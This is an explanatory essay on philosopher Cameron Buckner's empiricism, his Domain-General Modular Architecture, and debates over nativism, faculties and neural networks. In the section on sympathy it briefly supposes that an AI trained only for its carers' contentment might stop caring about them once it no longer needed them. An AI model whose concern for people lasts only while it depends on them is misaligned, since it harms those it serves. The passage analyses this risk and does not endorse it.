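# Cameron Buckner on deep learning, empiricism and the minds of language models

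## Buckner's version of empiricism

Cameron Buckner is a philosopher of cognitive science who writes about artificial neural networks, animal minds, and what a mind must contain before it can learn anything. He studied computer science and philosophy at Texas Tech University, and his early papers include work in answer set programming, a logic-based branch of AI in which people write knowledge as explicit rules. In 2016 he co-authored a study of whether ravens take account of what an unseen rival can see. He worked at the University of Houston until 2024 and then took up a chair at the University of Florida, according to his curriculum vitae (Buckner 2024). He published his first account of deep learning, "Empiricism without Magic", in 2018. In his book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) argues that the success of neural networks makes it more plausible that minds can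 reach rational thought without innate ideas.

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical weight, which determines how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. A network for recognising cats takes in the pixel values of an image, passes them through successive layers of units, and outputs a number representing its guess about whether the image shows a cat, though these guesses are useless until the network is trained.

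Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, gives a plain account of how training improves them. Programmers supply images with the correct labels, and a loss function turns the gap between guess and label into a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers it:

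new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

This procedure, gradient descent, repeats over a great many examples. "Deep" learning uses the same procedure with many layers. In language models, the label is a missing piece of text, so no human has to write it.

Nobody gives such a network a definition of a cat, which is why the technique has revived the old debate between nativists and empiricists. Nativists hold that human-like learning needs many innate concepts or special-purpose learning systems, where "innate" means at least "not learned". Empiricists hold that general-purpose learning mechanisms can extract the same knowledge from experience. Hardly anyone defends either view in its pure form. Nativists accept that people learn most of what they know, and empiricists accept that a mind with no structure would learn nothing.

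Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, say that empiricists and nativists disagree about the acquisition base, their term for all the unlearned psychological structures from which concept learning starts. Empiricists think it consists mainly of sensory and motor representations and domain-general learning mechanisms, which apply to many kinds of input and problem (for example, a memory store that can record any experience). Nativists accept all of these but think the base also includes abstract representations and domain-specific mechanisms, such as a frog's detector for flies.

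### The nativist case

The psychologist Gary Marcus gave the nativist position its best-known formula in AI. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. He says a true blank slate would set *k* and *r* to zero, reduce *a* to something like a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward, and leave the rest to *e*. He attributes essentially this view to John Locke, who compared the mind to white paper, and a similar view to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

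Marcus then argues that no such learner could work. Every learning algorithm generalises in some particular way, and the No Free Lunch theorem implies that none is best for every problem, so *a* cannot be zero. A parallel result applies to *r*. He also cites evidence from young animals and infants. Newborn babies can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and newborn chicks can tell the motion of living things from other motion. A 2017 study found that human fetuses late in pregnancy distinguish upright faces from upside-down ones, though they have never seen a face.

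Much of the nativist case rests on "core knowledge", the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's name for a small set of innate systems, each built around abstract variables. She counts at least six, which deal with objects and their motions, agents and their goals, social beings, approximate number, the geometry of navigation, and the geometry of object shape. She calls them innate partly because of experimental evidence and partly because it is hard to see how a learner could arrive at the idea of an object merely by associating sensations.

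Margolis and Laurence make the same point with a different example. They argue that a learner with no capacity to represent possibility could not form the idea of what might have been, and would not see the point of forming it. They also think Spelke's six systems are too few. In earlier work they listed 29 subjects for which the mind may have innate concepts or dedicated learning systems, including disease, tools, predators, kinship, status, morality and logic.

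Buckner thinks that nativists in AI treat this evidence as far more settled than it is. Developmental psychology has had serious replication failures, and some prominent nativists have acknowledged that these affect their best-known results. He also confines the dispute mostly to humans and a few other flexible species, so evidence from chicks would not count for much. These are fair reasons to be cautious about particular findings, but they don't explain the surviving findings in empiricist terms. His main reply concerns what he thinks empiricists were claiming in the first place.

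### From copying to transformation

Buckner takes from Locke and David Hume a position he calls origin empiricism, which holds that no ideas are innate, although general-purpose faculties may be. Faculties are general mental capacities such as perception, memory and imagination, each with its own way of working. Buckner argues that when Locke called the mind blank, he meant that it has no ideas before experience, not that it has no faculties. Locke and Hume both relied on innate faculties throughout. Even the twentieth-century behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour by conditioning alone, had to assume innate drives, reflexes and biases of attention before any conditioning could begin.

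Buckner uses the distinction to answer the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who accused Hume of cheating when he appealed to the imagination. They objected that a theorist of association had no right to it. Buckner replies that Hume's Copy Principle ("All our simple ideas in their first appearance are deriv'd from simple impressions") covers only the source of simple ideas and leaves open whether the imagination has to be learned.

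Buckner keeps the rule's form but replaces copying with transformation. His Transformation Principle holds that the mind's simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". Copying would leave the learner with a store of faded sensations, whereas transformation lets it change the structure of its input, for instance by discarding differences of position or combining edges into shapes, as the layers of a trained network do. The transformations must start out general, with no innate link to faces, tribes or biological species, but training may specialise them later.

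Later specialisation matters because Marcus uses the layout of the brain as evidence. The areas that handle many of the proposed innate subjects lie in much the same place across people, which suggests to him that genes play a large part in organising them. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment that weakens this inference. Researchers trained a domain-general vision model on a natural mixture of object and face recognition, and it developed brain-like functional specialisation that nobody had built in. Experience can therefore produce such specialisation, though the experiment doesn't establish whether it does so in infants.

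Buckner's version of empiricism allows for innate faculties. He places empiricist and nativist views on a continuum rather than in two opposing camps, ordering them by how many innate ideas each requires and how specialised those ideas are.

| Position | What the mind starts with |
|---|---|
| Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", read radically | A general learning method, with ever more data and computation |
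| Buckner | Several general-purpose faculties and no ideas |
| Spelke and Susan Carey | A handful of broad concepts, such as object, agent and number |
| Laurence and Margolis | Concepts or learning systems for some 29 subjects |
| Noam Chomsky in the 1980s | Possibly hundreds of principles and parameters of grammar |
| Fodor in 1975 | Nearly every simple concept, "carburetor" included |

In his 2019 blog post "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Sutton argued that programming human knowledge into machines has always proved less effective in the end than using more computation. Buckner doubts that Sutton meant this as radically as some readers think, and uses the radical reading only to mark the end of the scale. People can also move along the scale, as Chomsky did when he later reduced the grammar he considered innate to perhaps a single rule for joining structures. Bayesian models,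 which learn by updating the probabilities of hypotheses, can fall almost anywhere on the scale, depending on how much the modeller builds into the hypotheses beforehand.

### The DoGMA

Buckner calls his own position on this scale the "new empiricist DoGMA", short for Domain-General Modular Architecture. It rejects innate ideas and concepts, and holds that several active faculties work together to derive specialised knowledge from experience. Each faculty has domain-general inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some generalisations over others. Buckner advises engineers to model each faculty as a semi-independent network module with its own wiring pattern or learning algorithm, and then to make the modules cooperate.

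"Module" is a loaded word in this debate because Fodor used it in 1983 for systems that handle one kind of subject matter and cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind. Buckner's modules accept any subject matter and exchange information, though each shares more internally than with the others. He agrees with Fodor that a module has its own distinctive operations and a fixed neural architecture, but it need not occupy its own area of the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same contrast as one between horizontal faculties, which are domain-general like Buckner's modules, and vertical faculties, which are domain-specific. It traces the horizontal kind back to Plato and Aristotle, while the vertical kind may date only from the end of the eighteenth century.

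Earlier architectures such as ACT-R and SOAR also model the mind as a set of cooperating parts, and unlike the DoGMA they exist as complete working programs. However, they usually mix networks with hand-written rules, while Buckner wants every module to be a network. No existing system contains all of his faculties. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of his UC Irvine talk, *Moderate Empiricism and Deep Learning Research*, which describes deep learning as already committed to the DoGMA. Researchers who take the radical lesson from Sutton do not share that commitment.

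### Tree search and convolution

The sharpest exchange between the two camps is about programs that play board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi the same way. DeepMind's team described the learning as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus objects that much of what made the programs strong was there from the start. They choose moves with the help of Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible sequences of moves and replies and keeps statistics on which ones turn out well. DeepMind's programmers wrote this procedure themselves rather than having the programs learn it, and they also supplied the rules and the structure of the board. For Go, they added a sampling method that exploits the board's symmetry, but they left it out for chess, where rotating the board changes the game.

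Marcus supports the point by comparing the later programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no tree search and no rules, only the screen, the score and the joystick moves. He suspects that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and infers that the later programs are strong partly because of their extra innate structure. He had no test result to support this, so the inference is only plausible.

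Buckner answers that tree search is compatible with origin empiricism if the same mechanism applies equally well to a wide range of other domains. He finds it "more suspect" that the designers fitted some of the network's settings to Go, but he adds that such settings need some value and hardly amount to the knowledge nativists have traditionally had in mind. This deals with only part of Marcus's list. The rules of Go are specific to Go on any definition, so a program given them in advance starts with domain-specific knowledge. Tree search also fits the DoGMA less well than Buckner suggests. It may satisfy the ban on innate ideas, but it is a hand-written symbolic procedure, and he wants modules made of networks.

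The other disputed case is convolution, the design behind most of the early successes in image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detector to every patch of an image, so what it learns about a cat's ear in one corner holds everywhere else, a property called translational invariance. Marcus counts it as innate knowledge, and LeCun's own justification of the design in 1989 supports him. LeCun said that good generalisation requires "some a priori knowledge about the task".

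Buckner again asks how widely the bias applies. He compares it with the views of Descartes and Leibniz, who thought that our innate idea of space contains more or less all of Euclid's geometry. Convolution implies far less about space than Euclid's postulates do. It is also useful well beyond space, for any data in which the same pattern can appear in different positions, such as audio in which a sound recurs at different moments. He adds that the design came from anatomical research on the visual system, not from nativist psychology.

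Some critics think that admitting built-in biases concedes the debate to rationalists. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) reports the argument of Childers and colleagues that networks with so many of these biases support the rationalist tradition, and Kant's long list of innate principles over Hume's few laws of association. The paper replies, as Buckner does, that empiricists always assumed innate dispositions, so admitting them is no retreat. The history supports this reply, but it doesn't settle how many biases an empiricist may admit, which depends on what "domain-general" means.

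### Is "domain-general" sharp enough?

Buckner explains domain generality by the range of inputs to which a mechanism responds. Margolis and Laurence argue in *Making sense of domain specificity* (2023) that this is the wrong measure. For them, a domain is a subject matter, and a mechanism is domain-general when it deals with many subject matters and treats them as different from one another. A mechanism that learns only about physical objects is then just as domain-specific as one that learns only about tools, even though the world contains far more objects than tools. If they are right, Buckner needs to revise the part of his continuum that ranks innate concepts of object and number as more general than those of disease or kinship because they apply to more things. On their account, the concepts on Spelke's list are no more general than those on the longer lists.

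They also distinguish domain specificity from functional specificity, which concerns how many kinds of operation a mechanism can perform. Their example is modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". A mechanism that applies only this rule performs one kind of operation, but it can work on premises about any subject.

Tree search also looks domain-general, because it performs one operation, looking ahead through options, that applies to many problems outside board games. So far this supports Buckner. But Margolis and Laurence hold that a mechanism is domain-specific if any one of its input, processing or output is specialised. On their view, even a general statistical procedure is specific to faces if it receives only faces. The tree search in a Go program receives Go positions and returns Go moves, so it is domain-specific by their test, and Marcus is right.

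The disagreement is therefore partly about what to classify. Buckner is classifying a type of procedure, while Marcus is classifying the procedure as DeepMind installed it, including the rules. Convolution is less of a problem for Buckner because a network that sorts photographs still handles animals, tools and buildings, and distinguishes them, after installation. Buckner's definition leaves open whether "domain-general" applies to procedures or to installed mechanisms. Once a writer specifies which, the term can settle both cases.

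Rothschild makes a similar distinction about learning as a whole. He takes the success of gradient descent in vision, language and games as good evidence that one learning mechanism can serve many domains. But the whole learning system may still not be domain-general, because a general mechanism can operate alongside innate biases about number or agency. Rothschild does grant empiricists the important point that deep learning has undermined an old argument for nativism, which held that nativism must be true because nobody could give a workable account of learning.

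### An empirical hypothesis without a formal statement

Vagueness about the central term contributes to a broader complaint, that Buckner never states the DoGMA formally. Rushing and Herrmann (2025) raise it in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, in *Philosophy of Science*. They argue that the DoGMA is a substantive claim about how minds work, and that researchers need a precise version from which to derive predictions. Buckner could have placed it within Marcus's formula or devised a better framework, they say, but he did neither. They suspect that his view is subtler than the formalised ones, which they think makes the omission worse. Veselý (2025), in *Cameron J. Buckner*, a review in Czech, adds that the architecture is very general and that nobody has implemented it as a whole, so for now it exists only as theory.

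Part of the formal work looks easy, because Marcus's formula can already express the DoGMA. He lets *a*, *r* and *k* each be domain-general or domain-specific, so an empiricist can set *k* to zero, allow only general formats in *r*, and replace the minimal *a* with several powerful general algorithms. The caricature Buckner complains of is in Marcus's description of empiricists, and the formula doesn't depend on it. But the formula has no scale for measuring how general an algorithm is, and without one it yields no predictions.

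Buckner wants engineers to settle the matter by building some agents with innate abstract knowledge and others with only general capacities for learning, then comparing them on a range of important tasks. He chose the acronym as a warning against hubris, and he calls the DoGMA an empirical hypothesis, to be kept only while it fits the balance of evidence and supports fruitful research. That is the right attitude, but the comparison also needs a criterion for deciding when the hypothesis has failed. If a network with perception and memory fails at some task, a defender can always add another faculty, and Buckner allows that the list of faculties may change without harm to his basic point. The ban on innate ideas is easier to test. There would be strong evidence against it if general-purpose networks kept failing at something children learn easily, but succeeded as soon as engineers gave them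 one particular concept to start with.

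## The mental faculties and the networks that model them

The DoGMA depends on its faculties to explain what nativists explain with innate concepts. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the opening chapter of his book, Buckner (2023) matches five faculties with philosophers who wrote about them and with networks that might model them.

| Faculty | Philosopher | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | John Locke | Convolutional networks |
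| Memory | Ibn Sina | Episodic controllers |
| Imagination | David Hume | Generative networks |
| Attention | William James | Transformers |
| Sympathy | Sophie de Grouchy, with Adam Smith | Early work on social learning |

Buckner regards the networks as partial models and does not claim that any of them has a real imagination. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 142 Cameron Buckner*), he described each faculty as the solution to a computational problem that both brains and machines face. The pairing of a network with a faculty can therefore fail if the network doesn't solve the problem, or if it solves it in a way that has little to do with the philosopher's account.

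### Perception

Locke thought the mind forms general ideas by abstraction, leaving out the details in which particular things differ. He admitted that this is hard even for a triangle, because the general idea must be neither right-angled nor oblique, neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed the passage, asking whether children must combine countless inconsistencies before they can talk about their sugar-plums. Berkeley and Hume proposed that we picture one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. But the mind must then choose a suitable example and know which of its features to ignore. Hume could attribute this ability only to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

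In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner argues that convolutional networks solve both puzzles. Triangles and chairs are hard to recognise because the same object produces very different images as its size, position and angle change. Engineers call these differences nuisance variation. Buckner defines one format as more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in those tasks.

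A convolutional network achieves this tolerance by repeating three operations. For example, in a row of five pixels, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark, a filter subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the right, x(i) − x(i+1), so the result is positive wherever brightness drops. Rectification then sets negative numbers to zero, and pooling keeps only the largest number.

| Step | Second pixel bright | Fourth pixel bright |
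|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Filter | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −1, 1 |
| Rectify | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Pool | 1 | 1 |

After filtering and rectification, the two rows still differ because the response has moved along with the bright pixel. Pooling removes this difference. The final 1 means that brightness drops somewhere in the row, and a uniform row would give 0. The network has abstracted away the position, so its output covers both cases without depicting either, which is a modest version of what Locke wanted.

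Pooling also loses the number of bright pixels, since the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1 just as a row with one bright pixel does. The output can still be used to detect edges, but not to count. Buckner allows for this by defining abstraction relative to particular tasks, and he leaves open whether convolution and pooling could ever yield ideas such as number or logical validity without extra components.

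Full-sized networks learn the numbers in their filters by gradient descent. They apply many filters at once and pool over small neighbourhoods, so they gradually discard information about position while later layers combine edges into angles and angles into shapes. Buckner cites a textbook example in which using the same filter across the whole image makes edge detection about 60,000 times more efficient. A network with only three layers could in principle approximate the same function, but it might not be trainable in practice. The roboticist Rodney Brooks once used chairs to illustrate what AI vision could not do. A generation later, by 2018, several convolutional networks could label chairs in a standard collection of photographs with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy.

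To solve Hume's puzzle, the network has to go the other way, from the category to an example. Nobody can recover the position from the final 1 in the small calculation above, but large networks keep more information. Buckner cites a 2016 study which found that details such as an object's position were easiest to read from the deepest layers. Engineers can also train a second network to fill in likely details, and in 2015 researchers used one to draw new chairs from many angles. Buckner concludes that Locke and Hume each described one direction of a two-way process.

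Convolutional networks resemble the brain less closely than they first appeared to. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported "simple" cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and "complex" cells that respond to it across several places. Kunihiko Fukushima built an early convolutional network on this pattern in 1979. Later researchers confirmed the two kinds of response but did not find the two kinds of wiring that Hubel and Wiesel had inferred. Networks also make mistakes that people don't. An engineer can add noise that a person barely notices to a picture and cause the network to misidentify the object with high confidence.

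Buckner replies that the brain and the networks share a "generic mechanism", a term he takes from the philosopher Catherine Stinson. Both alternate linear steps, which detect features, with nonlinear steps, which make the detection tolerant of variation. This shared mechanism is enough to support his claim that general-purpose machinery can produce abstraction, but it doesn't show that people see the way these networks do. A 2018 study he cites found that rhesus monkeys' performance predicted human performance on individual images better than the networks' performance did.

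### Memory

Ibn Sina, the Persian philosopher known in Latin as Avicenna, placed memory last in a series of internal senses. Each processes the output of the one before, and the results become progressively less like raw sensation. A separate faculty stores how things look, while memory stores their significance, such as the hostility a sheep perceives in a wolf. This example is hard to reconcile with Buckner's empiricism, because Ibn Sina thought a sheep would fear a wolf even if it had never met one.

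When a neural network trains on a new task, it tends to overwrite the weights it learned for the old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid this by having two memory systems. One quickly records individual events, and the other slowly extracts general patterns as the brain replays those events among others.

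An episodic controller is an engineered version of the fast system. For each action it has tried in each situation, it stores the highest total reward that followed. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored cases, averages their rewards for each available action, and picks the action with the highest average. One success is enough to change its behaviour, whereas gradient descent usually needs many repetitions.

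This kind of memory is useful but limited, because the controller stores how well things turned out, not what happened. It has nothing like the memory Buckner discussed in the interview, of a typical Thanksgiving dinner blended from ten real ones. He places such cases partway between memory and imagination, though he still thinks the two faculties differ in their pure forms. The basic controller also uses an ordinary lookup table as its store, so, like tree search, it doesn't meet his requirement that every module be a network.

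### Imagination

Hume relied on the imagination for the jobs that his laws of association could not obviously do. Buckner, in *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, takes from Fodor a list of four such tasks that empiricists supposedly cannot explain:

1. producing examples of an abstract category to reason with
2. fusing simple ideas into new composites, such as a unicorn
3. making decisions in new situations on the basis of simulated experience
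4. distinguishing causal from semantic relations between thoughts, since one thought may trigger another through habit or be connected to it by meaning

His main example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network turns lists of random numbers into images while another learns to distinguish those images from real photographs, and training them against each other improves both. After training, each list of numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a "latent space", where nearby points produce similar images. Picking a new point produces an image of a face or a cat that never existed, and this is Buckner's answer to the first task.

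For the second task, he points out that directions in this space can correspond to features. Moving along one direction may rotate an object, and adding or subtracting coordinates can combine features in ways the training images did not. Buckner tried Hume's examples, including "winged horses, fiery dragons, and monstrous giants", on a system that uses text to guide a GAN, and got dreamlike but recognisable pictures. For the third task, he cites DeepMind's Imagination-Augmented Agents of 2017, which simulate possible futures before choosing an action. He doesn't work out an answer to the fourth task, although it is the closest to reasoning.

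The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf criticised these answers at a 2024 conference session on Buckner's book and published his comments in 2025 as *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*. He thinks Buckner has misread the first task, and that Fodor wanted to know how past associations affect present thought. If someone has often heard a bell before eating, the thought of a bell may lead to the thought of food, but nothing in the thought of the bell records that history. A GAN goes from the general idea of a bell to a picture of one, which is a different task.

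Weiskopf is right that a GAN is the wrong example for that problem, but ordinary networks already offer a solution. Training stores the history in the connection weights, and the weights then determine which activity follows which. Weiskopf notes that Fodor described a solution of this kind. That solution helps empiricists in general but gives the imagination no special role.

Weiskopf's other objection concerns composition, the ability to combine known ideas according to their relations. Buckner writes in his book that image generators such as DALL-E show perhaps the most impressive compositionality of any artificial system so far. In reply, Weiskopf cites tests of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which many image generators used. In one study CLIP scored above 92 per cent on single descriptions such as "red cube", 31.4 per cent on new combinations of two described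 objects, and zero on new relations such as "cube behind cylinder". A variant trained further on a toy world of three shapes and four spatial relations scored perfectly on its training examples and zero on everything else, which suggests that it had memorised the examples. In another study, people judged that only 22.2 per cent of DALL-E 2's pictures matched prompts describing a relation between two things. DALL-E 2 did well on "child touching a bowl" but badly on "monkey touching an iguana", probably because the first resembles more of the training data.

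These results count heavily against the systems Buckner was praising, but they concern models from 2024 and earlier. Newer image generators follow instructions about several objects and their arrangement far more reliably, so the failures don't show a limit of networks in general. This progress doesn't answer another of Weiskopf's points, that an empiricist model of human imagination has to learn from roughly the kind of experience people have. If a generator succeeds only after seeing far more captioned pictures than any child could, its success shows that learning without innate concepts is possible but leaves open whether children learn that way.

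### Attention

William James described attention as withdrawing from some things to deal effectively with others. Buckner pairs him with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current word's query against the keys of the words available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. When a model continues "The keys to the cabinet", it needs to give the word "keys" enough weight to choose "are" rather than "is".

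Buckner also treats language under this heading. In the Brain Inspired interview, he suggested that human grammar may depend on a system of pointers that keeps track of places in a sentence's structure. On that view, grammar is a sophisticated form of attention, perhaps combined with memory. In his opening chapter, he cites researchers at the AI company Anthropic who identified parts of transformers that they call induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. Some of the same heads also respond to items merely similar to A and B, such as the same word in English and French. Buckner takes this as a hint that literal copying and abstract transformation are closely related, which would bring his revision of Hume's Copy Principle closer to the original.

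However, the transformer is a weak model of what James meant by attention. James described a scarce resource that follows interest and effort and goes to one thing at the expense of another. A transformer computes many attention weightings in parallel and can spread each across the whole text. It also has nothing like the bodily feeling that James considered essential to the mind, and Buckner names emotion as perhaps the weakest point of recent deep learning.

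### Sympathy

Sophie de Grouchy translated Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* into French and published it in 1798 with her own *Letters on Sympathy*. Smith had explained moral feeling through our ability to imagine ourselves in another person's place. De Grouchy traced sympathy back to infancy. She thought a baby depends on the people who care for it to relieve its pain, so it becomes attached to them and sensitive to how they feel. Later, signs of suffering in other people cause a similar pain, and reflection extends this concern to strangers and eventually turns it into ideas of right and justice.

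Buckner suggests building AI systems along these lines, so that prosocial behaviour develops from moral sentiments. This would also address a practical difficulty he raised in the interview. A system that learns from reward needs some measure of how well it is doing. Go and Atari games provide one in the score, but ordinary life doesn't, and Buckner thinks engineers could learn from how emotions appraise situations. Rushing and Herrmann call the proposal perhaps his most novel suggestion for engineers, but say it needs more detail before engineers can use it.

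One missing detail is what dependence would mean for a machine. In de Grouchy's account, a child's concern for others grows from its own needs. Engineers would have to give a system something like those needs and then make sure it came to value its carers for their own sake. If it learned only that it gets more reward when its carers are content, it might stop caring about them once it no longer needed them.

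Sympathy is also the hardest faculty to call domain-general, since it concerns other beings and their feelings. De Grouchy's account helps because it derives sympathy from pleasure, pain and attachment. But if she is right, a mind acquires sympathy, and Buckner could remove it from the list of faculties a mind starts with.

Buckner has made a couple of passing remarks on the broader risks of AI. In a 2018 article from the University of Houston, he said that knowing how these systems work matters more as people come to rely on them. In the 2022 interview he wondered, half joking, whether machines might one day outthink us in ways we couldn't work out, and said that "we might really be in trouble" if so, though he added that he is "not a singularity theorist". Neither remark amounts to a position on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

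### Several modules or one network?

In his book, Buckner uses "Control Problem" to mean the problem of coordinating a system's modules. For example, a system with both a memory and an imagination must not mistake what it imagined for what it remembers. AI safety researchers usually use the phrase for a different problem, that of keeping powerful AI under human control.

Buckner recommends that engineers draw on ideas such as Hume's view that memories are usually more forceful and vivid than imaginings. Vividness would not help a system much in telling the two apart, because a GAN's invented faces can look as sharp as photographs. It would be simpler to record which module produced each item. Deciding which module to rely on is harder. One option is to use rewards to train another network to choose between them. As of 2022, Buckner had not seen anyone use this method to arbitrate between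 stored memories, visual imagery and inner speech.

Transformers raise the question of whether the modules are needed. Engineers use much the same design for text, images, sound and protein structures. In a language model, the preceding text serves as a short-term memory, and the model can describe imaginary situations without a separate imagination module. These facts support the domain-general half of the DoGMA but count against the modular half, because Buckner advises engineers to give each faculty its own wiring pattern or learning algorithm, and a transformer mostly stacks copies of the same block.

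Buckner's view has some flexibility, since he allows that one faculty may turn out to be a mode of another. But if every faculty can be a different use of one uniform network, engineers can no longer use the word "modular" as a guide to what to build. The DoGMA would then differ from the radical reading of Sutton mainly in how it describes the finished system.

Agents built around language models seem at first to support Buckner's view that faculties are solutions to computational problems. In a typical design, a program calls the model repeatedly, saves notes where the model can find them later, and lets it use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. The separate memory makes up for a weakness in the model, since its weights normally stay fixed while it works and it can take in only so much text at once.

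This support is limited, however. The notes are often plain text files and the tools are usually hand-written programs, so these agents look more like the mixed architectures ACT-R and SOAR than like a set of cooperating networks. One language model does most of the planning, imagining and selecting. It has also learned from a vast amount of human writing before anyone attaches a memory to it, so we can learn little from the finished agent about what a mind must start with. A better test would compare a single network with a modular one, given the same data and computing power, and measure whether removing a module damages the abilities that its faculty is supposed to explain.

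### Can old philosophy guide engineers?

Buckner hopes the history of philosophy will help engineers to design such systems. Rushing and Herrmann think he shows what machine learning can teach philosophers but gives engineers too little guidance, because he doesn't say clearly enough which historical ideas to adopt, which to avoid, or how to tell them apart. Their main example is Ibn Sina. Once Buckner has set aside Ibn Sina's mistaken claims about the brain, they argue, he is left with the idea that the mind processes information in stages of increasing abstraction. Engineers already know this, and cognitive science has given them more detailed and more plausible versions of it.

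In the interview Buckner made a more modest claim. He compared an engineer reading philosophy to a landscape painter visiting the Scottish Highlands, who comes away with ideas about what to paint but no instructions for painting it. He thereby largely concedes the objection, and the five pairings support his critics. Convolutional networks came out of research on the visual cortex of cats, and the work on memory drew on modern psychology and neuroscience. Sympathy is the only one of the five faculties for which the philosopher's idea came first, and nobody has yet built a machine that models it.

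## What a network's successes and failures show

Buckner argues in his book that current networks are evidence about minds, and this evidence can support a weaker or a stronger conclusion. He does not argue that the networks are intelligent, rational or conscious. He calls them at best "slivers of rational agents", and thinks it would be confused to give AlphaGo a medal for beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, because the program doesn't care whether it wins.

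### From proof of concept to explanation

On the weaker conclusion, a network is a proof of concept. If a network with no innate ideas learns to recognise chairs from photographs, then a system of that kind can get that knowledge from that kind of input. One such network is enough to refute the claim that no learner could acquire the knowledge without built-in concepts, whether or not the network resembles a brain.

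Buckner also wants to show that people actually learn without innate domain-specific knowledge. Philosophers of science call this a "how actually" explanation, as opposed to a "how possibly" one. Similar behaviour in networks and people cannot establish such an explanation, since two systems can reach the same result in different ways.

Here he relies mainly on Stinson's idea of a generic mechanism, which he applies to convolutional networks and the visual cortex. *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models* (Stinson 2019) treats networks as idealised models, which leave out much of what they represent, and Stinson's dissertation describes them as approximations to generic brain mechanisms. On her view, we can draw conclusions about a brain from a network if both belong to the same abstract kind of mechanism, defined by its types of component and how they connect. For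 example, a plastic model pump and a heart both push fluid through one-way valves. If a leaking valve lowers the model's output, we can expect the same of the heart, because the effect depends on structure they share. We can't conclude anything about hearts if the plastic cracks in the cold, because that depends on the model's material.

Gualtiero Piccinini sets a similar requirement using "aspects", properties that a system has because of how its parts are arranged and that carry only some of its causal powers. A network can help explain a human ability if it reproduces the organisation behind the relevant aspects of the brain, even if it lacks the brain's other features.

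Lisa Miracchi's account is meant to work even for people who think every mental act is conscious and a network therefore shares nothing truly mental with us. Studying the network might still reveal physical conditions that a creature must meet to have a mind. To show this, a theorist needs a model of the mental ability, a model of the network, and a third model of how changes in physical features affect mental ones. Buckner admits that these linking models are still largely unknown, so the stronger conclusion remains a goal for research.

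Networks lack bodies, childhoods and friends, as well as the brain's chemical signals that work at several speeds, the insulation around its nerve fibres, and its many cells that are not neurons. On Stinson's account, a difference does no harm if it lies outside the mechanism that networks and brains share, so these differences alone don't refute Buckner. But nobody knows which of these features the mind depends on, so it is hard to confirm that the shared mechanism is the part that matters.

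Learning is a bigger problem for Buckner. If people and convolutional networks share a mechanism for seeing, we would know how a mature visual system works but not how it came to work that way, because genes might specify in a brain what gradient descent produces in a network. The comparison would support origin empiricism only if children and networks also shared a starting point and a way of learning. Most of the image networks he discusses learned from huge sets of labelled photographs, which no child receives. For vision, then, the proof of concept is strong, but the "how actually" claim is unproven.

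### Performance and competence

Critics of deep learning often conclude from a network's mistakes that it lacks some human capacity. This inference is risky because competence, the underlying capacity, differs from performance on a particular test. Performance also depends on attention, memory, the instructions and the answers the test allows. A child may fail a sum she knows how to do because the teacher reads it out too fast, or give the right answer by copying it without being able to add.

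Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, adds that people who seem to disagree about the evidence may actually disagree about what a competence is. Some critics say that networks do no "real" learning, because a real learner could demonstrate what it has learned from formal definitions. Buckner points out that children never really learn to walk or talk by that standard.

He had first studied this problem in research on animals. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing or wanting, to others. Chimpanzees have some success responding to what another chimpanzee can see when the two are competing, but they mostly fail in cooperative tasks. The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli say that chimpanzees lack a theory of mind because it requires explicit reasoning about mental states across very different situations. In *Morgan’s Canon, Meet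 Hume’s Dictum*, Buckner replies that people seldom meet this standard either. Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on the ability in most everyday social dealings, and that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children".

Buckner calls the mistake anthropofabulation. It combines a habit of defining vague psychological terms by human ability with an exaggerated view of that ability. It also makes researchers overlook unfair tests. Christophe Boesch, whose review Buckner cites, found that experimenters had often tested children with other humans, near a parent and with familiar objects, while chimpanzees had to deal with another species and unfamiliar objects. Researchers who assume that human ability doesn't depend on such help will think these differences unimportant.

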